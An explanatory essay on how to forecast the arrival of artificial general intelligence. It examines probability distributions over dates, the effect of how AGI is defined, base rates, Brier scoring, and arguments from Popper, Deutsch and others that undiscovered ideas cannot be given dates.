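# Forecasting artificial general intelligence when its design is unknown

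## What a timeline forecast claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. A timeline forecast is an estimate of when the first such system will arrive, given either as a date or as a probability for each of a range of dates. AI companies, governments and people choosing careers plan around these estimates, which range from next year to the next century. Some critics consider such forecasts meaningless because nobody knows which problems remain to be solved before AGI can be built. Forecasters answer that they don't need a list of those problems because they can work from past cases and trends. Both positions are easier to judge once it is clear exactly what a forecast claims and how anyone could find out that it was wrong.

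### Dates and distributions

The phrase "AGI by 2030" leaves out how likely the speaker thinks it is. In April 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind wrote that human-level AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. *Fortune* reported that wording under a headline that made it a prediction, "Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030" (Nolan, 2025). A person can call an event plausible at 15% but would normally predict it only above 50%.

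A probability distribution over dates supplies the missing part. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay of March 2026, works through the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is well known for expecting AGI early. Kokotajlo's threshold is an AI system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord divides Kokotajlo's probabilities by American presidential term:

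| Period | Chance of arrival in this period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| Up to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 63% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 76% |
| Later | 24% | |

Several different years could summarize this forecast. The most likely single year (the mode) is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median, by which he gives a 50% chance of arrival, falls in 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest 10% of the probability, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord points out that almost anyone who heard "four years" would take it to mean three to five, whereas Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance of a wait of more than 25 years.

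A distribution also changes as time passes, even if its author learns nothing else. Suppose January 2029 comes without AGI. Kokotajlo had put 28% on arrival before that date, so the remaining 72% must be rescaled to 100%. The chance of arrival in the next four years rises from 35% to 35/72, or about 49%, and the median moves from 2030 to early 2033. A newspaper could truthfully report that Kokotajlo had pushed his date back by about three years, but he would have made no mistake, since he had thought AGI would probably not come before 2029.

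A forecast may need to leave some probability for AGI never arriving. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) distinguish writers who treat a transformation of humanity by AI as inevitable from those who call it likely. They place the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the more cautious because he thinks that current trends will probably continue and that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, is probably feasible, but that nobody can guarantee either in advance. Anyone who shares that caution should assign some probability to AGI never arriving, and a median date alone does not show how much.

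### How the definition moves the date

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, distinguishes two levels of AGI. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he used "AGI" for a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do. He now often calls this "minimal AGI". Full AGI covers the entire range of human cognition, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. In December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg thought minimal AGI could be about two years away, with full AGI three to six years after that.

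Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, reserves the term "AGI" for systems that meet a high standard. In an interview published in January, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he said that AGI would have to show every cognitive ability that people have, "and I mean all". It would have to be able to come up with a new theory of physics or a new genre of art, and also have the physical skill of an athlete. He estimated that such a system was five to ten years away.

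Most of the gap between Legg's headline forecast of two years and Hassabis's of five to ten comes from their different definitions, since Legg's figures put full AGI five to eight years out. Definitions do not explain every difference, though. In July 2026, Hassabis wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AGI was probably "only a few short years away". He was using much the same definition as before, so his forecast itself had changed.

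The two standards also need different tests. For minimal AGI, Legg proposes testing a system on a broad set of typical human tasks, then giving teams of people full access to it for months to look for a weak point. If they find none, the system counts as minimal AGI. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes Hassabis's proposed "Einstein Test", in which a system is trained only on what people knew up to 1911 to see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Almost every person would fail this test, so a system could match typical people at everything they do and still fall short of AGI in Hassabis's sense.

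Even one person's usage can vary. In September 2026 Legg and Hassabis launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that their launch essay defines AGI by all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, which is the high bar. Legg also told the *Financial Times* that it was premature to declare AGI achieved, but it is unclear which of his two definitions he meant. Others set an even lower bar than Legg's lower one. Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* that argued for counting current systems as AGI, which would put the date in the past.

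Ord thinks the term is still useful despite this vagueness. In the Forethought essay, he compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers inside the cloud cannot say exactly when they entered it, but they were right to plan for it from the valley. Forecasters only need to state the threshold they are using, and forecasts with different thresholds predict different events.

### Inside and outside views

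A base rate is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. A commuter whose train ran late on 20 of the last 100 workdays can put the chance of a late train tomorrow at 20%. The set of cases she counts is her reference class, and she has to choose it. Suppose snow is forecast for tomorrow. It snowed on 10 of those 100 mornings, and the train was late on 6 of the 10. If she counts only the snowy mornings, her estimate rises to 60%. Those mornings are more like tomorrow than the full 100 are, but there are only 10 of them, and she has no formula for weighing similarity against sample size.

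People who estimate from base rates take what psychologists call the outside view, while the inside view starts from the details of the case at hand. A couple planning a new kitchen would be taking the inside view if they allowed one week to strip out the old one, two for pipes and wiring and three for cabinets, and expected to finish in six. For an outside view, they could ask a dozen neighbours how long their kitchens took, and might find that most took ten to fourteen weeks. They wouldn't need to know what had gone wrong in each kitchen, because the neighbours' totals already include delays that nobody would have thought to list, such as late tiles or a leak behind the wall.

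The outside view appeals to people who forecast AGI because it doesn't require a list of the remaining problems, which nobody can write. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* compares two approaches. In the first, forecasters consider the inner workings of AI, guess which developments matter most, and build a distribution from those guesses. The second, an outside view developed by the researcher Tom Davidson, uses only a little information about AI itself. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, given that nobody had built it yet.

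Choosing a reference class for AGI is difficult because nobody has built AGI before, so every candidate class consists of something else, such as other technologies or other research goals. Fisher and Severini argue that people disagree about AI's future largely because they hold different beliefs about how technology develops over the long run, and much less because they disagree on technical facts. The choice of reference class is one way such beliefs can affect a forecast, even if the forecast seems to involve only counting past cases.

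### How to score a probability

Forecasters are calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. One can check a weather forecaster by counting how often it rained on the days she gave a 70% chance of rain. A single dry day among them is almost no evidence about her calibration.

Calibration alone is a low standard. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Her colleague gives a 70% chance on 20 of the days, and it rains on 14 of them. He gives 20% on the other 80, and it rains on 16. He is also calibrated, and his forecasts are far more useful. The Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures this difference. The score for each forecast is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability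 and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Over the 100 days, she averages 0.21 and he averages 0.17, while someone who said 50% every day would average 0.25.

Suppose Anna gives a 30% chance that AGI, on a definition both accept, will arrive by the end of 2030, and Ben gives 70%. If it doesn't arrive by then, Anna's Brier score is 0.09 and Ben's is 0.49. Lower is better, so Anna did better, but Ben had given this outcome a 30% chance, and outcomes with a 30% chance happen often. A bystander who had trusted the two equally should now favour Anna only mildly, by 7 to 3, the ratio of the probabilities they had given to what happened. If Anna's 30% is in fact the right figure, the bystander would need roughly fourteen independent questions of the same kind to favour her by 100 to 1, but the first AGI can arrive only once.

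Errors are easier to detect in confident forecasts. Ord quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in early 2025 that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would come "almost certainly no later than 2030". If "almost certainly" means 98% and no such AI arrives by then, Amodei's Brier score would be 0.96, where 1 is the worst possible. A rival who had said 50% would have given that outcome 25 times the probability Amodei did. Most published distributions could not be contradicted this strongly by the outcome of any one year.

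### Imprecise, worthless, far away

Someone who doubts AGI forecasts may mean that they are imprecise, that they are no better than ignorance, or that AGI is far off. People often infer the second claim from the first, or the third from the second, but neither inference is valid.

Few forecasters would deny that their forecasts are imprecise. Ord's 80% interval for the arrival of AI powerful enough to transform the world runs from 3 to 100 years. Expert opinion also changes quickly. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin recalls making a video early that year about why experts had come to expect AGI later than before. By the time he published it, the mood had reversed.

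A forecast this imprecise can still be useful. No doctor can name the year a 60-year-old heavy smoker will die, but an insurer who ignores the smoking will lose money. Davidson's 8% by 2036 and Kokotajlo's 76% by January 2037 both leave the date very uncertain. They were made in different years and use different thresholds, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but a government would spend its money very differently depending on which one it believed.

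"No better than ignorance" is also hard to define. For unrelated yes-or-no questions, ignorance might mean answering 50% each time, but that doesn't work for dates. Someone who gives 50% to AGI by 2030 and 50% to AGI by 2060 implies that AGI has no chance of arriving in the thirty years between, which is a strong claim that ignorance can't justify. Any consistent way to express ignorance about the date is itself a probability distribution, which somebody has to choose. A critic who calls the forecasts worthless therefore has to name a distribution that would do just as well, or argue that probabilities have no meaning here.

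Even if the critic shows that nobody can forecast AGI, it doesn't follow that AGI is far away. "Not for at least fifty years" is also a timeline forecast, and a confident one, since it gives almost no chance to any of the next fifty years. If Anyone Builds It's *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page that accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, gives two historical examples. When the physicist Leo Szilard warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939, he could not have known that the first test was six years away. In 1903, about two months before the Wright brothers flew, the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years. These examples prove little, because anyone could collect as many about inventions that never came, but they do show that an invention can be close even when nobody knows its date. Forecasters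 can also underestimate progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most of them had done so over the previous eighteen months.

It is also a mistake, for the same reason, to conclude from "nobody knows" that AGI must be coming soon. In the Forethought essay, Ord warns government ministers against treating uncertainty as permission to believe any date they like within the credible range. He compares ministers who do this to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not. A mayor who permanently evacuated the town, as though the eruption were certain, would also be misreading the forecast.

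## The argument that unknown parts cannot be estimated

Critics who call AGI forecasts worthless usually have a particular argument in mind. A builder can say roughly when a house will be ready because she knows what goes into a house and how long each part takes. Nobody can do the same for AGI, because nobody knows what goes into it. As a series of premises, the argument runs:

1. Nobody knows the design of AGI or which new ideas it needs.
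2. People can estimate how long a project will take only from parts whose difficulty they know.
3. Base rates and trends cannot stand in for those parts.
4. Therefore, forecasts of when AGI will arrive have no basis.

Critics often leave the third premise unstated, but the argument fails without it. The couple who asked their neighbours about kitchens got a usable estimate without knowing what would go wrong in their own kitchen, so critics have to explain why forecasters of AGI can't do something similar.

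### When experts judge well

Some support for the argument comes from psychology. Decision researchers had tended to find that experts judge poorly, while cognitive scientists had tended to find them impressive. *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) traced the conflict to the fields each group studied. Decision researchers had mostly looked at fields like clinical psychology, where experts judge behaviour, and cognitive scientists at fields like physics, where experts judge things that don't change. The paper concluded that experts' performance depends heavily on the task.

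Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, two researchers who study the future of AI, applied this work to AI predictions. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, list ten features of a task that go with good or poor judgment:

| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do poorly when |
|---|---|
| what they are judging stays the same | it keeps changing |
| they are judging things | they are judging behaviour |
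| they agree about what they see | they disagree about it |
| the problem is fairly predictable | it is hard to predict |
| people accept some errors | people accept almost none |
| the task comes up repeatedly | it comes up once |
| they find out whether they were right | they never find out |
| they can analyse the problem objectively | they have only subjective analysis |
| they can split the problem into parts | they cannot ("problem not decomposable") |
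| aids to decision-making are common | such aids are rare |

Feedback is one of the most important of these. Kahneman and Klein, two psychologists who reviewed the evidence on expert intuition in 2009, cite an estimate that chess masters can recognize 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on the board. Strong players need about a decade of serious play to learn that many, and during that time they keep finding out which of their moves were bad. Nobody has seen an AGI arrive, so no forecaster has had that kind of correction. The only feature Armstrong and Sotala find clearly in the forecasters' favour is that people expect them to make errors.

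This is good evidence against trusting an AI researcher's gut feeling about a date. It is weaker evidence for premise 2, because experts can do poorly even when an estimate is possible. Armstrong and Sotala also point out that where experts fail, a simple formula often does better, even one built from the experts' own criteria. A base rate is a very simple formula, so this research gives some reason to try the methods that premise 3 rules out.

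### Grind and insight

Armstrong and Sotala write that AGI might come about through grind, which is progress that comes from a lot of hard work and money, or through insight, which is progress that depends on a new idea. People are fairly good at predicting grind. For example, video game studios often miss their release dates, but seldom by a very large margin, even though making a game takes a lot of creative work. An extreme example is Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, in which the efforts of many engineers average out to a smooth curve.

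Insight is much harder to predict. Armstrong and Sotala ask how anyone could estimate the time needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still open when they wrote. Mathematicians at least knew exactly what they had to prove, whereas nobody can say what new insights AGI needs, if it needs any.

AGI is more likely if any one of several different insights would be enough. If ten independent routes to AGI each have a 10% chance of succeeding within a decade, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Armstrong and Sotala accept this kind of reasoning in principle, but want good grounds for believing that the alternative routes exist.

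Armstrong and Sotala also criticize forecasters who rely on grind. Many predictions in their collection assume that AI will arrive once computers match some property of the brain, such as its number of operations per second. Such a prediction is justified only if the forecaster has shown that no new insight is needed, and many skip that step. Armstrong and Sotala think supporters of whole brain emulation, the proposal to scan a human brain in detail and simulate it on a computer, are among the few who make a convincing case that grind would be enough. If the supporters are right, premise 1 is too strong, because people already know one design in outline. A forecast for brain emulation would then give a latest plausible date for AGI, and any insight that led to an easier design would make that date earlier.

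Armstrong and Sotala stop short of the critics' conclusion. After reviewing 95 past predictions, they recommend that forecasters state far more uncertainty.

### Two unknowns out of three

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, gave a more precise version of the argument in 2021. His main example was a 1988 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated from studies of the retina that the human brain performs about ten trillion operations per second. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and AI with human abilities to arrive at around the same time. Supercomputers had reached that speed by 2010, but AI with human abilities had not arrived.

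In Yudkowsky's account, the date of AGI depends on three factors. One is the computing power available in each year, which Moravec could read off a graph. Another is how much people know about building minds, which is much harder to measure. The last is how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge, since people who understood intelligence better could build it on a smaller computer. If *C*(*t*) is the computing power available in year *t*, *K*(*t*) is the state of knowledge and *R*(*K*) is the computing power needed with that knowledge, then AGI becomes possible in the first year when

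*C*(*t*) ≥ *R*(*K*(*t*)).

Moravec knew *C* and assumed *R* equaled the brain's figure. Yudkowsky thinks forecasters know almost nothing about *R* and little about how *K* grows, and that either gap is enough to ruin the forecast. He made the same objection to Bio Anchors, a 2020 forecast that used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing power AGI would need.

A forecaster might also use the formula to reply. Suppose computing power doubles every year. If Moravec's figure for *R* was too low by a factor of a thousand, his date is only ten years too early, because ten doublings multiply computing power by about a thousand. Someone who knew *R* only to within a factor of a trillion could still place the date within a range of about forty years, which is imprecise but still informative. This reply assumes that computing power will keep growing and that some achievable amount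 of it would be enough to produce AGI with existing knowledge. If today's methods could not produce AGI on a computer of any size, the date would depend on new ideas, and the graph of computing power would be little help in predicting it.

Yudkowsky considers it a safe bet that someone will eventually build AGI, because human brains prove that general intelligence is possible and people keep making progress towards it. He objects to predicting when it will happen.

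### Six unsolved problems

A recent version of the argument names some of the missing parts. Yarrow Bouchard writes on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Bouchard (2025), in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, lists six problems that researchers would have to solve first:

- Hierarchical planning means breaking a task into nested smaller tasks, as a person does when making a sandwich involves getting bread and getting bread involves walking to the kitchen.
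- Continual learning means learning all the time, whereas the developers of current models train them and then release them in a fixed state.
- Learning from video is difficult because a single pixel carries no meaning in the way that a word does.
- Data efficiency means learning from a few examples. AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the video game *StarCraft II*, learned from 971,000 human games and then from the equivalent of 60,000 years of play against itself.
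- Generalization means coping with things that the training data did not cover well.
- Reliability means getting a task right 99.999% of the time, if that is what people manage, when a model gets it right 90% of the time.

Bouchard thinks that large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots, have made no progress on any of these problems. On this view, AGI cannot arrive until the problems are solved, and nobody can predict progress in basic science. Bouchard calls it "completely forlorn" even to guess whether the wait will be 30 years or 120.

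Bouchard also defends premise 3 by following the physicist David Deutsch in comparing extending a trend without a theory of its cause to believing in magic. Trends in AI are also ambiguous. Someone who looks at AI as a whole sees fast progress and might expect AGI soon, while someone who looks only at the six problems, and agrees with Bouchard that the field has made little progress on them, might expect to wait centuries. This is a serious difficulty because the data don't show which trend to extend. But Deutsch's rule seems too strict. Armstrong and Sotala describe Moore's law as a highly successful model that works without identifying causes, and anyone who refused to use it for lack of a theory would have made worse predictions about computers for decades.

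Bouchard concludes that dates are unknowable, but in the same essay calls AGI "very unlikely" within the next five to ten years, arguing that researchers probably won't solve all six problems that quickly. This timeline forecast may be reasonable, but it relies on a rough judgment of how hard the problems are and how slowly work on them has gone. If such a judgment can support a forecast for the next ten years, premise 4 is false as stated. Bouchard could still hold the weaker view that people can say something useful about the next decade but not about the decades after it.

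*Against AGI Timelines* is more consistent. It argues from the history of technology that nobody can predict when an invention like AGI will arrive, and it treats the case for a long wait as no better than the case for a short one. One reader who mostly agreed with the essay concluded that if neither case is any good, there is no default forecast that puts AGI more than ten years away, and so no reason to call people overconfident merely because they expect it sooner.

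### Are current methods enough?

Premise 1 combines two claims. The first, which hardly anyone disputes, is that nobody can write down a design and show in advance that it will produce AGI. In *AGI, ASI, A*I* (2026), a collection of researchers' remarks on whether AGI needs better algorithms, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman says "it's hard to know what we need". The second claim is that some of the necessary ideas do not exist yet. People who work on AI disagree about this. If current methods are enough, engineers already have the design but can't be sure it will produce AGI.

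Dario Amodei of Anthropic is among those who expect current progress to get most of the way to AGI. In the same collection, he says that simply eyeballing the rate at which capabilities are increasing suggests that AGI will arrive by 2026 or 2027. He extrapolates from this trend and names no further idea that must be found first.

Many other researchers think that new ideas are needed. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, who both won the Turing Award for work that modern AI depends on, have argued that AGI will take a lot of fundamental research. LeCun's published research plan centres on systems that learn an internal model of the world and use it to plan, and Sutton's centres on systems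 that learn continually from their own experience.

Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a similar argument in a November 2025 interview. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he divides the recent history of AI into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, with another age of research to follow. He thinks models need to learn more efficiently, as people do. Three days after the interview came out, he clarified that scaling would keep improving models but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). He has ideas about what that is but said he could not discuss them freely. So premise 1 may be true for the public but less true inside a few companies, and outsiders can't check whether that is the case.

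Sutskever nevertheless gave a forecast of five to twenty years for AI that learns as people do and then surpasses them. In 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind named continual learning, models of the world, and better reasoning and planning as the missing pieces. He has described DeepMind's effort as half scaling and half innovation. Yet by October 2026 he expected AGI within three years. Neither man thinks a missing idea makes AGI impossible to forecast or means that it is far away.

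How much a missing idea delays AGI depends on how big the idea is. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander (2026) lists the main discoveries that led to current language models, from neural networks in the 1950s to the transformer, the architecture of nearly all language models, in 2017 and models that reason at length before answering in 2024. Any of these could count as a new paradigm. The wait for AGI may be short if it needs one more step like the one in 2024, but a step as large as the invention of neural networks could mean starting again almost from the beginning. People who say that AGI needs a new paradigm often don't specify how large a step they mean.

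In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), two AI safety researchers, who appear under their first names, argue over the size of the gap. One of them, Tsvi, holds that a powerful mind requires many separate ideas about algorithms, that evolution found them through an enormous search, and that people have found only a few. Tsvi's earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, calls this the "conceptual AGI" view. As evidence that much is still missing, Tsvi points out that language models do poorly on truly novel tasks, need far more data than people do, and can do much less with their knowledge than a person who knew as much.

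The other researcher, Abram, put the chance of AI that rapidly improves itself without limit by 2029 at about 50%. He agreed with Tsvi about the weaknesses but thought AI companies had a good record of fixing them. The first GPT models learned only to imitate human-written text, which limited them to roughly human performance. From late 2022, developers also trained chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. This raised the limit, because people can recognize a better answer than they can write. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced models trained on problems whose answers a computer can check, which reduced the dependence on human judgment. Abram counted these as two major changes of method in the past four years and saw no reason why more shouldn't follow.

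An audience member at a live debate between Abram and Tsvi objected that their exchange was like whack-a-mole. Abram could suggest a fix for every flaw Tsvi named, but the audience member thought they should expect further flaws that nobody had thought of yet. Abram accepted that there might be many more. He answered that developers who fail to fix a flaw can try again, so they don't need a complete theory of intelligence in advance. They may not even need to fix every flaw themselves, if AI becomes good enough at AI research to do it for them.

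Events since then have weakened part of Tsvi's case. In 2025, Abram's example of poor performance on novel tasks was that language models asked to prove a new theorem would often assume what they had to prove. A system that regularly did this could not get full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the problems are new and every answer is a written proof. In July 2026, AFP reported that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had announced full marks for their AI systems at that year's contest. Bouchard's claim of no progress on planning is also harder to defend, since by late 2026 AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. However, mathematics and software are unusually favourable cases because a computer can check much of the work. Success there is weaker evidence about continual learning or tasks with no clear right answer.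 As of December 2026, nobody can yet specify a design known to work, and it is still unclear whether any major idea is missing.

### When the number of tasks is unknown

Simple arithmetic can test premise 2. Suppose a project consists of five tasks that a team must do one after another. Each takes 2 years on average, with a standard deviation of 1 year, and a delay in one does not change how long the others take. The averages add up, so the project should take 10 years on average. The variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations, add up to 5, so the standard deviation of the total is the square root of 5, or about 2.2 years.

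Now suppose that the team doesn't know how many tasks there are. Each time it finishes one, there is a one-in-five chance that this was the last. The number of tasks, *N*, then follows what statisticians call a geometric distribution, with a mean of 5 and a variance of 20. The project still takes 10 years on average. If μ is the average length of a task and σ its standard deviation, the variance of the total time *T* is

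Var(*T*) = E[*N*] × σ² + Var(*N*) × μ² = 5 × 1 + 20 × 4 = 85.

The square root of 85 is about 9.2, so the estimate is now 10 years, give or take 9.2. The unknown number of tasks accounts for 80 of the 85, so learning more about how long each task takes would barely improve the forecast.

The estimate is poor but still informative. The project has a 36% chance of needing only one or two tasks and an 11% chance of needing more than ten. The team worked this out without knowing what any of the tasks would be. Premise 2 is therefore false as stated, because a forecaster doesn't need a list of parts if she knows roughly how long such parts take and how many there tend to be.

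If the team has finished five tasks and still isn't done, the chance that the next one is the last is still one in five, and the expected wait is still 10 years. Honest forecasters could therefore say for several decades that the project was 10 years away. They might look foolish, but every one of those forecasts could have been correct given what the team knew.

In the third case, the team knows nothing about the number of tasks. It has no values for E[*N*] and Var(*N*), so it can't calculate a spread, and here the critics are right. But many cases fall between the second and the third. Suppose the team knows only that the chance of there being at least *n* tasks is 1/*n*, so that there is a 10% chance of ten or more and a 1% chance of a hundred or more. The average number of tasks is then infinite, and so is the expected time, so the team can't give an average time with a margin of error.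 It can still usefully report a 90% chance that the project needs fewer than ten tasks.

All of this assumes that the tasks come one after another. If separate teams could work on all five at once, the project would take only as long as its slowest task, which is about 3.2 years on average if the lengths follow a normal distribution. With ten tasks it would take about 3.5 years, so the number of tasks hardly matters in that case. Researchers are already working on all six of Bouchard's problems at the same time, so it would be wrong to add up the times they need. But developers do have to work in sequence on flaws that they can discover only after fixing earlier ones, as in the whack-a-mole objection.

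People who disagree about AGI fit different cases. If Amodei is right that current methods are nearly enough, AGI is like the first project, in which the remaining work is mostly grind and the margin of error is modest. Hassabis lists a few tasks but gives no reliable length for any of them, so his margin should be wider. Abram's position resembles the second case, because he doesn't know what the next flaws will be but has seen how quickly developers fixed the last few. Tsvi thinks many ideas are still undiscovered, which would put AGI closer to the third case, as does Bouchard's refusal to choose between 30 years and 120. Bouchard's confidence about the next five to ten years doesn't fit that case, because someone who knew nothing about the number or difficulty of the tasks could not rule out that they were few and easy.

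The second case depends on the one-in-five chance. A team that had finished dozens of similar projects could get that figure by counting. Nobody has finished a project like AGI, so forecasters must draw on looser comparisons, such as other inventions, famous problems in mathematics or the past progress of AI itself. A critic who accepts the arithmetic must rely on premise 3 and argue that these comparisons are too loose to supply any figure.

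## Whether an undiscovered idea can have a date or a probability

Two older arguments, if sound, establish premise 3 without any need to examine particular comparisons. The first, from the philosophy of science, is that anyone who predicts a discovery has already made it. The second, mostly from economics, is that a probability is only a feeling unless past frequencies or a theory support it.

### Predicting the wheel

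The philosopher Karl Popper wrote *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) against theories, such as Marx's, that claim to find laws of history and predict its next stage. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, an essay about the book, quotes the preface, where Popper argues that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. He concludes that nobody can predict the course of history, and that theories that try to do so are misconceived.

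The argument depends on the claim about knowledge, which Popper supported by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". McDonough (2021) notes in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* that Popper found this reason convincing but admitted it was not a proof. Popper said he had proved separately that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a machine, can predict its own future results. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation but could not have known what people would later learn about producing food.

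In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre retells an example of Popper's. Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is. The speaker describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realizes that nobody will invent the wheel, because he has just invented it.

MacIntyre applies this argument only to radically new concepts. Jules Verne wrote about flying machines before anyone had built an aeroplane, but MacIntyre doesn't count this as a counterexample, because anyone who knows what a bird is and what a machine is can put the two together. AGI, a machine that can do the cognitive work people do, also combines two familiar ideas, and people have talked about such machines for decades without inventing one. So the argument can apply only to ideas that AGI may need and that nobody has had yet, not to AGI itself.

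David Deutsch, the physicist whose rule about trends Bouchard borrowed, has developed Popper's argument further. He distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. In *Against Bayesianism*, he told Walker that nobody forecasting energy production in 1900 would have included nuclear power, because scientists had only just discovered radioactivity and did not know that it could produce energy. On this view, any claim that people will solve a problem "within X years" is prophecy. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch also rules out assigning a probability to any outcome that new knowledge will significantly affect. If he is right, a forecaster who gives AGI a 30% chance by 2035 is making the same mistake as one who predicts a specific date.

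### Knowing when without knowing what

The wheel example shows that nobody can state the content of a radically new idea before somebody has it. A timeline forecast gives only a time, or a probability for each of several times, and a forecaster can sometimes give those without knowing the details. Half of any sample of iodine-131, a radioactive form of iodine, decays in about eight days. A physicist can't say when a particular atom will decay, but she can give it a 50% chance of decaying within eight days and a 75% chance within sixteen.

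An example from MacIntyre illustrates the same distinction, although he uses it for another purpose. He argues that people can't predict their own decisions before they make them. He imagines a chess player who always makes the same endgame moves as his identical twin. The player is hesitating between moving his knight and his bishop when someone tells him that his brother faced the same position yesterday. He can now predict his move if it is described as the one his brother made, but not if it is described as moving the knight.

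People can also describe a discovery by what it will do, which lets them forecast it without making it. The Stone Age speaker could have said that within ten years somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads. That would have been a forecast about the wheel, or about something that did the same job. Mathematicians could discuss for centuries when somebody would prove Fermat's Last Theorem because they knew what the theorem stated and lacked only the proof. "Somebody will find a way for AI systems to learn continually" is the same kind of forecast.

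*Thoughts on short timelines* (2018), a post that argues against expecting AGI soon, says it is extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to predict a specific result of a complex process, such as which hashtags will be popular in May 2038. AGI would instead result from a broad trend, and people have evidence about broad trends.

MacIntyre's second argument concerns mathematics. He imagines a program that analyzes the state and history of the field and identifies some unproved formulas that mathematicians will prove within ten years. He says such a program would need a procedure for telling provable formulas from the rest, and that the logician Alonzo Church gave strong reasons to think no such procedure exists for arithmetic or anything richer. But Church's result concerns a procedure that gives the right answer for every formula. MacIntyre's program needs to identify only some, and it could choose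 formulas that resemble problems mathematicians have recently solved. It would sometimes be wrong, but a probabilistic forecast allows for errors.

Deutsch's ban on probabilities therefore needs more support than the wheel example, and he does not seem to apply the ban consistently. In the same interview he praises *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, which predicted a collapse at about that date. He reckons it was only five years out, and he admires it for explaining why the Soviet system could not last. He could fairly answer that the Soviet Union's weaknesses were already visible, so the forecast depended little on new knowledge. But then the objection to AGI forecasts depends on how much new knowledge AGI needs, which is the disagreement over premise 1. Popper's conclusion had the same limit. He claimed to refute predictions of history only to the extent that the growth of knowledge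 may influence events, and he left room for predictions of what will happen under stated conditions.

### Whether discoveries have a rate

The comparison with radioactive decay has a weakness. Physicists know the half-life of iodine-131 because they have watched enormous numbers of identical atoms. A forecaster asking when somebody will have a particular missing idea is more like a physicist with one atom of an unknown isotope, whose half-life could be less than a second or billions of years. If the atom hasn't decayed after a month, the physicist can rule out the shortest half-lives but still can't say much about whether it will decay in the next year.

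Some evidence suggests that discoveries are regular in bulk. MacIntyre, citing the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, accepts that researchers can explain how many discoveries of certain kinds occur in a given period. In 1963 Price described how the scientific literature had been doubling every ten to fifteen years for a very long time. Moore's law is another example. But these regularities come from adding up thousands of contributions, and AGI may depend on one or two.

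On the morning of 19 September 1994, Andrew Wiles was close to giving up on a gap in his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He took a last look to understand why his approach had failed, and suddenly saw how to fix it. Even the best-informed person may not foresee a particular idea. But Wiles was taking the inside view, judging from the details of his own problem, and an outsider could have estimated his chances from how often similar gaps had been repaired. Suppose, to invent a figure, that mathematicians had repaired half of all such gaps within two years of finding them. An outsider who knew this could have given Wiles even odds of doing the same without understanding the mathematics. A real forecaster would have to find the actual figure.

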